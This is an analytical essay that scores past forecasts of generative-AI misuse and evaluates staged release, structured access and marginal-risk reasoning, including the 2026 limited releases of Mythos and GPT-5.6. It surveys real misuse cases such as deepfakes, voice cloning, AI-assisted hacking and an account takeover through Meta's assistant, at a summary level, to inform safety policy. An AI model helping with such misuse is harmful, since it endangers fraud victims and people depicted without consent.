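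When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it listed four possible malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, quotes the list in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). All four have since happened with some language model, so precision is 4/4. But people have also used text and code models to write malicious programs and sexual stories about children, and to pass off machine-written fiction as their own. The list omitted these three uses, so recall is 4/7, or 57 percent.

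These figures depend on how finely the scorer divides misuses, and would change if, for instance, fake job applicants were counted as a separate kind. They depend even more on which models the scorer includes. OpenAI found no clear misuse of GPT-2 itself in the nine months it spent looking, so if the list was a forecast about that model in 2019, its precision was zero.

### The kinds of misuse that forecasters named

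*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed early forecast. It had 26 authors, built on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, and considered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. It describes its scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts", so it would be unfair to judge them strictly as predictions, but they are a good record of what well-informed people worried about.

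They cover 19 kinds of attack. Five involve drones, self-aiming rifles and other physical weapons, so we can't check them against a record of generative model misuse. At least seven of the other 14 have a clear counterpart among the known cases.

| Scenario in 2018 | Later case |
|---|---|
| Chatbots that win a victim's trust | Fake dating agency with an AI receptionist, reported in 2026 |
| Automated search for software flaws | The Hunan group's agents, 2026 |
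| Automated hacking | Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 |
| Automating criminals' routine work, such as handling payments | Part of a payment system for an illegal market, December 2022 |
| Estimating how much each victim would pay | Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 |
| Attacks on AI built into products | Takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant, 2026 |
| Fake recordings of political leaders | Biden robocall, January 2024 |

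Some of the details were also accurate. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to produce many variants of a malicious program, run them past the 60 or more scanners on VirusTotal, and keep whichever went undetected. A Russian espionage group's agents did something similar in 2026. But none of these cases resembles their scenario of a crowd of bots that overwhelms a website by browsing like humans. Broad scenarios are also easy to match to events in hindsight, so seven out of 14 probably overstates how accurate the predictions were.

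None of the 19 scenarios involves sexual images, although face-swapped pornography was already spreading on Reddit while the paper was being written. The paper mentions it in a passage on how media companies can respond to disinformation, as an early sign that people might stop trusting video evidence. This presented the abuse of women as a problem of political deception. The harm didn't depend on deception, since viewers on the Reddit forum knew the videos were fake.

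The most serious omission was intimate images generated without consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said someone had generated such images of them. It also cites an estimate that 96 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic.

By 2022, developers of image generators could easily have foreseen sexual misuse. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes a collection of open face-swapping models that has been growing since 2017 and supports nearly 200 programs for making fake nudes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites OpenAI's risk document for DALL·E 2, among other works, as recognising that image models can produce nudity, hateful content and violence.

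A safeguard is also evidence that a developer expected the misuse it blocks. Stability AI evidently foresaw that people would use Stable Diffusion to make sexual images, because it released the model with a filter for them, though users could turn the filter off.

It is harder to judge whether ElevenLabs foresaw misuse. It let anonymous users clone voices at launch, but its ability to trace audio suggests that it had given some thought to abuse. Five years earlier, Brundage and colleagues had warned that companies were already selling software to imitate voices and that people could use it for impersonation and disinformation, though they did not mention cloned celebrity voices reading out racist jokes. In 2024, Clark reported in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft was not yet releasing VALL-E 2, a system that could copy a voice from three seconds of audio. A year later, Microsoft released VibeVoice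 and withdrew it within ten days.

Philip Wang's website, ThisPersonDoesNotExist, was an early warning about StyleGAN's faces. Wang did not work for Nvidia, so we can't tell from the site whether Nvidia's own researchers expected fake profiles.

Forecasts about text models became more specific once such models were in wide use. In January 2023 OpenAI and outside researchers judged that language models would be useful to propagandists and would probably transform influence operations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT*, they also expected propagandists to turn to open-source models if companies restricted access to the best ones. OpenAI announced its first five cases of such operations 16 months later. There is some support for the prediction about open models, since the user whom ChatGPT refused to help against Sanae Takaichi also mentioned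 running DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a risk document published with the model in March 2023, had sections on influence operations, cybersecurity and weapons. The first two dangers have since appeared, but biological weapons remain a prediction with no known case.

### What people did with GPT-3

Few developers have compared their expectations with what their customers did. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) does this for GPT-3 and Codex.

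OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations since 2018. It designed its rules for customers and its abuse detection systems mainly to address misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. By March 2022 it had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

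OpenAI had not anticipated some of these misuses at all, and had expected others but underestimated their scale. It underestimated spam, which was on the GPT-2 list in 2019. Racist role-play is closer to a misuse it failed to foresee. The 2019 list did mention abusive content, but only for posting on social media, whereas someone acting out a fantasy with a chatbot may have no other audience. It is debatable whether such role-play is misuse at all, as it was with the sexual stories in AI Dungeon.

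A wrong forecast can lead to a poor safeguard. OpenAI capped the length of text GPT-3 could produce because it expected propagandists to want long texts, like the misleading articles people had written by hand in past influence operations. In a pilot study with customers who needed longer texts, the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be a bigger risk. Later operations used its models for both short and long texts, including tweets for the Rybar network and whole articles for newspapers in Latin America.

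The wrong emphasis also caused delays. OpenAI admits that it was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Existing academic tests of language models were little help in finding the gaps, because they often did not reflect the misuse the company was seeing.

OpenAI's 2022 account gives no figures for each kind of misuse and covers only what the company detected. An advertisement for a miracle cure is easy to recognise, but a request for a newspaper article about sanctions looks much the same whether it comes from a journalist or a propagandist. When OpenAI began publishing threat reports in 2024, it found five influence operations within months. The 2022 account is therefore good evidence that spam and racist role-play were common, but weak evidence that propaganda was rare.

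### Who misused the models, and how often

Marchal and colleagues, half of them at Google DeepMind, studied the same question using media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. They collected cases with a tool that gathers material from millions of sources, including social media, blogs and news sites, and added a keyword search of their own. After they removed duplicates, 191 cases remained. Two researchers read each report separately to identify the tactics, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

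In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used a model's ordinary abilities instead of attacking the model. These were the five most common tactics. The researchers counted each medium and each tactic separately, so a case can appear more than once.

| Tactic | Count | Main media |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 56 | Audio 28, video 21 |
| Inventing a person, such as a fake expert | 48 | Text 18, images 17 |
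| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 44 | Text 24, images 15 |
| Faking evidence, such as documents or events | 34 | Images 16, text 12 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | 24 | Images 11, video 11 |

In one case a finance worker sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI imitations of several colleagues.

Politics was the most common motive. Marchal and colleagues matched a tactic with a goal 249 times, of which 66 were attempts to influence opinion, 51 were for profit and 45 were for scams and fraud. Differences in coverage may explain why these counts seem to support earlier fears of disinformation while OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 does not. OpenAI was watching one text model from 2020 to 2022, whereas Marchal and colleagues included cloned voices and fake images from a later period. Journalists are also far more likely to write about a fake politician than about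 medical spam.

Relying on the press also skewed other parts of the count. Only three of the 249 entries involved cyberattacks, but Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Some of that gap reflects better models, and some must be because hackers keep quiet about what they do. Sexual images appear 24 times, though fake-nude services had 24 million visitors in a single month of the period studied. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the media favour sensational stories and that companies may keep some attacks private. Their study is a better guide to the kinds of misuse that occur than to how common each kind is.

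Some of the uses that appeared were not on any list of predicted misuses. Harassers generated clips in which voice actors seemed to read their own home addresses. Two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby Congress for gun control. TikTok users made videos in which dead or missing children seemed to narrate what had happened to them. The last two uses may not break a model's rules, and the people responsible may have meant well, so they fit the definition of misuse only loosely.

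The forecasts were less accurate about who would misuse the models. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues thought that skilled, well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2. Most cases in the DeepMind study needed hardly any technical skill. Some of this difference arises because covert groups are harder to catch, but there was still a great deal of amateur misuse. Clark attributes the mistake to a habit of asking "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology". Few organisations, even intelligence agencies, have OpenAI's skills and money. He thinks misuse grew when simple interfaces arrived, which fits how soon it followed the release of FakeApp and DeepNude.

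Solaiman and colleagues foresaw part of this. They pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that trolls had goaded into posting offensive tweets without needing any technical skill. They also predicted a public text-generating service and compared it to software like FakeApp, which had let unskilled people make face-swapped videos.

### Right but early, or simply mistaken?

Few of the forecasts included dates. One exception is a survey quoted by Brundage and colleagues, in which 62 percent of respondents at Black Hat, a computer security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. At the time, the only publicly known attacks using AI were experiments by security researchers. The first known malicious programs made with a generative model date from December 2022, more than five years after the survey. The respondents may still have been right, because they were asked about AI of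 any kind and attackers seldom explain their methods.

Clark gave the press a rough date for language model misuse, and it was a good estimate for an offhand remark. At GPT-2's announcement, he said that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that this might change with "two or three more years of progress", according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*. That meant early 2021 to early 2022. The GPT-3 Reddit bot appeared a few months before that period, and OpenAI had described GPT-3 spam by the end of it. Propaganda took longer to surface, with the first confirmed operations in May 2024.

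Five years later, Clark himself judged the forecast more harshly. He wrote that everything on the GPT-2 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The effects had also been smaller than OpenAI expected, at least up to 2024. The most disruptive use of language models was probably churning out low-grade text to earn money online, which OpenAI had not listed. Clark considers this more a result of how the internet pays for content than a malicious use. The DeepMind study supports his view that the practice was common, with private users and small companies selling poor machine-written books and articles in bulk.

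Clark concludes that people who understand a technology can often predict what will eventually happen, but have a poor record of predicting when, how widely and how severely. He also thinks OpenAI should have done more experiments. It had tested whether readers believed generated news articles, but had no comparable evidence for its warning about impersonation. In 2019 he had already told reporters that many people outside the company were "better at thinking what it can do maliciously", according to BetaNews' *Fake news*.

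A less charitable reading is that the early alarm was wrong. Clark recalls that many people in 2019 saw the partial release as odd marketing, or as the work of young people making claims about a world they did not understand. An undated prediction that a technology will be misused is almost certain to come true, so it shows little foresight when it does. The model was also limited. MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* reported that it often wrote "superficially coherent gibberish" when journalists tried it, though they also found it remarkably good at times.

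Even believable text might have had little effect. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, which tested generated news stories on readers, reports that language models could produce credible articles in bulk, but that none of the sets of stories changed readers' attitudes towards immigration.

The critics of OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2 have the better case. The company feared that people would misuse them, and no such misuse came to light in the following months. Some may have gone unseen, but nothing suggests the kind of harm OpenAI had in mind.

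The alarm was much more accurate as a warning about language models in general. Spam, fake personas and abusive posts can do harm without changing anyone's political views. Models also became more persuasive, and by 2024 researchers had found that GPT-4 could persuade people in a debate as well as a human opponent could.

### The scores

The table scores the main forecasts on four points. Some entries are based only on a safeguard or a list of risks. That is enough to judge the kind of misuse but not the other points, which are marked "not scored".

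| Forecast | Kind | Timing | Actor | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | At least 7 of 14 happened; sexual images missing | Mixed: cloned voices and malicious scripts came within five years, hacking agents after seven | Right that less skilled people would become attackers | Not scored |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | 4 of 4 happened, with later models; 3 others missing | Close for spam, too early for propaganda | Mostly wrong: the visible misuse came from amateurs | Too high, in Clark's view in 2024 |
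| OpenAI's first defences for GPT-3 and Codex | 2 of 2 happened later; racist role-play missing | Too early | Not scored | Too low for spam |
| OpenAI on DALL·E 2, 2022 | Right for image generators; no known large-scale case with DALL·E 2 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Stability AI's safeguards, 2022 | Right: sexual images | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| OpenAI and outside researchers on propaganda, 2023 | Right, with some support on open models | No date given | Right | Too high at first; one campaign reached category 5 in October 2026 |
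| OpenAI on GPT-4, 2023 | Influence operations and hacking happened; no known biological attack | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

The forecasts scored well on the kind of misuse partly because they were broad. "Fake news" covers anything from a single article to a national campaign, and most of the lists had years to come true. The table also includes only well-known forecasts, and people are more likely to remember a warning if it later came true.

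### Judging how likely a misuse is

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a way to narrow a list of possible misuses to the ones a developer should prepare for. It uses three questions to assess one malicious use of one system at a time. The last column of this table applies the questions to GPT-2 and fake news.

| Stage | Question | How to find out | GPT-2 and fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
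| Plausibility | Can the system do it at all? | Experts try to make it happen | Yes |
| Performance | How well does it do it, compared with other methods? | Standard tests, experiments, estimates of cost | Readable stories, but someone had to discard the nonsense |
| Observed use | Do people do it in practice? | Monitoring by the developer, investigations, incident databases | No clear case by November 2019 |

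Much of the early alarm about GPT-2 was based on the first question. On the second, a propagandist who could already hire writers had little to gain from GPT-2, which is a good reason why misuse did not follow.

Goldstein and Sastry describe a similar gap in a 2023 study of biological risk, in which students used chatbots to identify four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and to get instructions for making them. Politicians and journalists took notice, but the researchers had not checked whether the students could have found as much with a search engine. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

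Even if a model performs well enough to be misused, people may not misuse it. In one field experiment, researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators a mixture of letters written by people and by a language model. The legislators answered the generated letters only slightly less often. Someone could evidently fake public opinion this way, but the experiment could not show whether anyone would.

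For the observed-use stage, Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording exactly what people did, who they were and how often they did it. These correspond to kind, actor and scale in the scores above. The scores also cover timing because a developer planning a release needs to know how long a misuse will take to appear. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate kind and actor with an imaginary terrorist group. Analysts correctly predict that the group will misuse a model, but they expect it to ask for new chemical weapons, and it instead uses the model to choose a time and place for an attack and to plan communications.

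Encryption is a similar case. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing the source code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities, including sharing child abuse images. Goldstein and Sastry warn that analysts tend to assume an adversary will behave as the analysts themselves would, which is the mistake Clark found in his own thinking.

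The framework can't help with a misuse that nobody has thought of. If Brundage and colleagues had applied it to their 19 scenarios in 2018, they would have learned more about each one but still wouldn't have tested for sexual images. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking for ideas in past misuses of similar technology. That would have worked here, because the Reddit videos already existed.

There is reason to be cautious about long-range forecasts. A review of 400 old forecasts from 16 papers found that most of the papers were right less than half the time. Experts have also underestimated how fast AI models would improve at mathematics. A misuse can therefore take years to appear and then become easy sooner than anyone planned for.

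More forecasters could check their past predictions. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* presents Daniel Kokotajlo's evaluation of an essay he wrote in August 2021 about how AI would develop over the next five years. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superhuman AI. His evaluation and Clark's are both weakened by the forecaster deciding what his own vague sentences meant.

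A forecast of misuse that other people could check would have to specify the type of misuse, who will commit it, how soon it will happen, and how many cases will be documented. For a new video generator, it might state that within 60 days of release at least one person with no programming skills will have used it to make a sexual video of a private individual, and that police or journalists will have documented at least ten such cases within a year. Any of these details could turn out to be wrong, whereas "people may use this model to create harmful content" is too vague to be proved wrong.

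## Can staged release use the time before misuse appears?

A developer who can't predict when misuse will start can still release a model in stages and watch how people use it. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019 and found no misuse, but the trial was unlikely to catch slow or well-hidden misuse. A delay is more useful for testing a model and preparing defences than for watching for misuse, and it lasts only until someone leaks, copies or matches the withheld model.

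### The GPT-2 experiment

OpenAI released the smallest of GPT-2's four sizes first so that its staff could see how people used it before publishing a larger one.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
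| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text from the largest version |

Four academic partners studied GPT-2 during the delay. OpenAI gave them the model under a legal agreement or let them generate text with the larger versions through an interface, without access to the weights.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested how convincing readers found GPT-2's text. For their first study, they picked the most readable samples. According to OpenAI, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. In the second study, a script discarded samples with obvious faults but nobody chose the best ones, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers' ratings for clarity, accuracy and believability made up a credibility score out of 10, which was 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72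 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion.

Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to release the largest version. Solaiman and colleagues report that the largest version's advantage was mainly in its best samples, so the average score may understate its value to a propagandist, who can discard the weaker ones.

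Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models generated propaganda consistent with each ideology. OpenAI learned from this proof of concept that such misuse was possible, which it could not have learned by watching forums where nobody had tried it.

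Watching for misuse was less informative, because intelligence services and careful criminals seldom reveal on public forums what they are doing. In August OpenAI said it might change its plans if people used the version it had just released maliciously. But how people used a small version could only partly predict how they would use a larger one, which might be good enough to attract different users.

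The staged release of GPT-2 had no control group. Salesforce published CTRL, a comparable text model, all at once, but comparing the two would be useful only if someone had watched for misuse of CTRL just as closely. GPT-2 was also of little use to trolls and spammers, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence of how well staging would work for a model they wanted.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs that month to show that holding the model back was futile. Outsiders therefore had a substitute about six months into OpenAI's nine-month delay.

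OpenAI kept to its timetable even though other developers had by then released larger models, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. From August onwards, the delay served more to demonstrate the process than to prevent misuse.

### A warning from early misuse

Solaiman and colleagues hoped the delay would give OpenAI time to analyse the risks, researchers time to reduce them, and the public time to become a little more sceptical of what it reads. A delay also gives the developer a chance to notice misuse of an early version before releasing the rest.

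The chance of such a warning depends on the number of users. The table extends the earlier example of a three-month trial with 1,000 users to larger trials, at the same rate of one misuse per 100,000 user-months. The last column assumes the developer notices one misuse in five.

| Users in a three-month trial | Average number of misuses | Chance of at least one | Chance that the developer notices at least one |
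|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A trial large enough to give a reliable warning will also contain a fair amount of misuse. If the developer notices a share *d* of misuses, about 3/*d* must occur on average for a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one. When *d* is one in five, that is 15 misuses. That many may be acceptable when the risk is spam, but not when the risk is that the model helps people start an epidemic.

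Real trials are even less informative, because developers choose testers whom they trust, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine.

Misuse can also start too late for a trial to catch it. The next table compares three trial lengths with the time to first report, for the twelve releases with a usable misuse date and for the five organised campaigns among the known cases.

| Length of trial | Releases with misuse reported by then | Campaigns reported by then |
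|---|---|---|
| 12 days, as for GPT-5.6 in 2026 | 3 or 4 of 12 | 0 of 5 |
| 90 days | 6 of 12 | 0 of 5 |
| About 265 days, as for GPT-2 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 5 |

These counts make trials look more useful than they are. Most of the twelve releases were open to anyone, and a small group of invited testers would probably have taken longer to produce the same misuse. The counts also leave out releases whose misuse nobody has found.

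But developers don't have to wait for real misuse to find out what a model can do. Testers can try to misuse it, as the Middlebury researchers did, and find out in weeks. This works even if none of the first thousand users is a criminal, though it doesn't show whether criminals will actually misuse the model.

### Time for defences and for the public

Extra time helps defenders only if they can build an effective defence. OpenAI's main technical defence against misuse of GPT-2 was its detector, which caught about 95 percent of the largest version's output. In August 2019 the company had estimated that a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

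That standard makes sense for the forum imagined earlier, where GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of a million posts. A detector that correctly classified 99.9 percent of both generated and human posts would flag 999 of each, so half of its flags would be wrong. At 99.99 percent, it would wrongly flag about 100 human posts, and nine in ten of its flags would be correct. Nine months was not long enough to reach that accuracy. Publishing the detector also let people with bad intentions check their text against it.

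A delay is more useful to software companies than to potential victims of sexual deepfakes. If companies can use a model to find flaws in their own programs before attackers have anything similar, they can fix those flaws and send users the update. But delaying Stable Diffusion by a few more months would not have shown anyone how to prevent it from using photographs on social media.

Public adaptation is harder to measure, and OpenAI reported no test of whether readers became more careful during 2019. In the Cornell research, readers who noticed errors in GPT-2's stories often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Readers would need to get better at telling true reports from false ones, because trusting everything less would make them doubt true reports too.

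### What ends the delay

Leaks can end a delay within days. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its first hosted release, and LLaMA's leaked seven days after Meta announced the model. The risk grows with the number of people who have the weights. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance that nobody does is 98 percent with 20 recipients (0.999²⁰) and 37 percent with 1,000, the number of researchers Stability AI planned to include.

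If a developer gives trial users the weights, a trial with enough people to reveal misuse may well end in a leak. A hosted trial avoids this problem because users never receive the weights, although someone may still try to steal them from the developer.

Replicating a model takes longer than leaking one, but the developer may not know when a replication is close. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other groups would publish something similar, and afterwards it was largely unable to find out how much progress they had made.

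Today, staged release is usually useful only until open-weight models catch up. The best measurement of that lag for hacking is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks.

The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. It did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on the networks. The gap between open-weight and closed models was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

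AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested only a few networks and a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. A long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so attackers would save money by switching. A separate AISI trends report uses other organisations' data to put the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

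The gap was similar for a much more capable model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its improvement in hacking was among the largest AISI had ever measured. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that the open-weight GLM-5.3 reached the same level. His lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) dates that model to August, 116 to 146 days after Anthropic's announcement.

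Uren (2026) argued on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already made it pointless to restrict Mythos. That was premature, since AISI found that the best open-weight model that month was comparable to closed models from February or earlier, before Mythos. But if Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, Uren was only a month or two early.

A gap of four to seven months is too short for a developer to see every kind of misuse before deciding. The organised campaigns in the record took a median of 312 days to appear. By then, a similar open model would probably have been available for months.

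### Release options and structured access

A timetable is only one of the things a developer can choose. Ovadya and Whittlestone separate what the developer releases, when, and to whom.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Content | A working system, the source code, the training data, the weights, or only a paper |
| Timing | At once, on a fixed date, after a review every two months, after an outside event, or in steps of increasing power |
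| Distribution | Everyone, people who apply, people who have passed an audit, or a trusted group of researchers |

Tying the release of GPT-2 to an outside event would have worked better than a fixed timetable. OpenAI could have promised to withhold the largest version until someone else published an equivalent, and then released it in August, when further delay would have done little to prevent misuse.

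Ovadya and Whittlestone also point out that publicity can be hazardous, because people with bad intentions may learn that a technology could help them. A developer who announces that a model is too dangerous to release is telling such people that it could be useful to them. This seems to have happened on a small scale with GPT-2, since press coverage apparently prompted much of the early talk of misusing it.

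A developer can also limit what the released product does. By 2019 Lyrebird was asking users to read particular phrases aloud, which made it harder to clone someone's voice without consent. OpenAI now has a similar rule for copying real voices. Unlike a delay, such a safeguard can stay in place after the public has access.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for permanent control of that kind. Under structured access, people use a model through a service the developer runs and never receive the model itself. The developer has to restrict what they can do with it and stop them from getting round the restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thinks cloud services are best for this, because software on a user's own machine is much harder to protect. The interface OpenAI offered its GPT-2 partners was an early example of structured access.

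The difference between staged release and structured access is clearest once misuse begins. Because ElevenLabs ran voice cloning as a service, it could announce within two days of confirming misuse that free users would lose the feature. Microsoft also withdrew VibeVoice's code quickly, but users already had copies. Structured access did not prevent the first misuse at ElevenLabs, but it let the company make further misuse harder.

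A hosted service lets its operator intervene, but the operator has to recognise misuse and want to stop it. Anthropic's reports show that a harmful request can look ordinary, and xAI deliberately let Grok's video generator produce sexual content.

### The limited releases of 2026

In 2026, developers and the US government began using limited releases mainly to give defenders and official testers a head start. Anthropic feared that Claude Mythos Preview would make large-scale attacks more likely (Nolan, 2026), so it gave the model first to technology and security companies. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

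Roughly 50 organisations initially had access to the model and used it to search their own software. Within about two months they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on the day of the launch that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

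Having partners look for flaws was a much better use of a delay than watching forums for trolls. The partners had the skills and motive to look, and many of them could repair the software themselves. They found 10,000 flaws, but users are safer only after someone repairs a flaw and they install the repair. Attackers can also study a published repair to work out what the flaw was.

The government took a more direct part in OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, when the White House asked the company in June to limit the model to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI, a government body,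 tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, that OpenAI could release it widely.

The 12-day preview of GPT-5.6 with 20 companies was unlikely to reveal real misuse. Even if each company had let 1,000 employees use the model, the preview would have amounted to about 8,000 user-months. At the rate assumed earlier, there would have been about an 8 percent chance of any misuse in that period, and employees of approved companies are probably less likely to misuse the model than the public. The preview made sense because it gave CAISI time for tests.

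An executive order from the same month directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). Thirty days is enough for many tests, but it is a short time to see misuse. Of the twelve releases whose misuse has a usable date, only five had a reported misuse by day 30, and none of the five campaigns had come to light by then.

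The government also forced Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline that month. This was possible only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. A government could order Zhipu to stop offering GLM-5.3 for download, but it could not recall the copies people already had.

### When publication helps defenders

A delay keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers, so it can do harm even if it works as planned. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publishing research is most dangerous when attackers could use it but could not have produced it themselves. Publication helps defenders most when it tells them something new, an effective remedy exists, and they can spread that remedy easily.

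Software flaws often meet the conditions that favour defenders. A company can usually write a fix in weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the company privately and publish later, often after about a month. Gokaslan cited this custom in criticising OpenAI's much longer delay.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with computer security holds for most misuse of AI. A fraudster with a cloned voice exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice. No software update can change that habit, and life would be worse if people stopped trusting familiar voices. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security.

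Hacking models are closer to the software case, since the flaws they find can usually be repaired. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that companies should therefore make their best hacking models widely available, with monitoring. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where specialist teams can watch and block them.

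Saxe is right that defenders gain from wider access, but monitoring seems to deter fewer attackers than he expects. Claude is a closed model, and attackers still used it for intrusions in 2025 and 2026.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues raise a different objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the risk of releasing a model should be measured by its marginal risk, the harm that the release adds to what people could already do with other tools, rather than by all the harm people do with the model. They say an assessment should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined did not complete all these steps.

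Combining marginal risk with the time until a substitute appears gives a rough limit on the harm a delay can prevent. Let *h*₁ be the monthly harm if the model is available and *h*₀ the monthly harm if it is not. If the developer waits *D* months and a leak, copy or rival provides a substitute after *W* months, the delay prevents at most

(*h*₁ − *h*₀) × min(*D*, *W*)

For GPT-2, *D* was nine months and *W* about six, so the last three months of delay prevented almost no harm. The difference between *h*₁ and *h*₀ was also probably close to zero, because GPT-2 added little to what spammers could already do. The formula leaves out defences that people build during the delay, which reduce harm afterwards. Building those defences was the main purpose of the delay for Mythos.

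In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues considered the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws automatically, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded and good tools already existed. They considered the risk high for non-consensual intimate imagery, because open image models made it much easier for people without special skills to make pictures of a particular person, and the defences were poor.

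The assessment of intimate imagery has held up well, but the assessment of software flaws is out of date. GLM-5.2 can now do what the best closed models could do a few months earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. The website was a proof of concept, but it is the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024. A low marginal risk can rise within two years, so a developer needs to repeat the assessment for each new model.

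The same reasoning applies to safeguards in models already available for download. Developers can still reduce misuse by adding safeguards, even when people have other tools. Kamachee and colleagues found that people made far less sexual material with the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 than with unfiltered models. They argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get past them, because many others give up or never start.

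For open image and video models, filtering the training data seems more useful than waiting a few more months to publish the weights. Stability AI's plan for a staged release failed within two weeks, but filtering its next model's training data probably had some lasting effect.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert's essay of 30 October 2026 is a good test of the case against delay, because he had earlier argued against it himself. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had welcomed the 6 to 18 months that open models usually needed to catch up with closed ones as a good balance between safety and a useful open ecosystem. But the gap was shrinking, and by July AISI estimated it at four to seven months for hacking.

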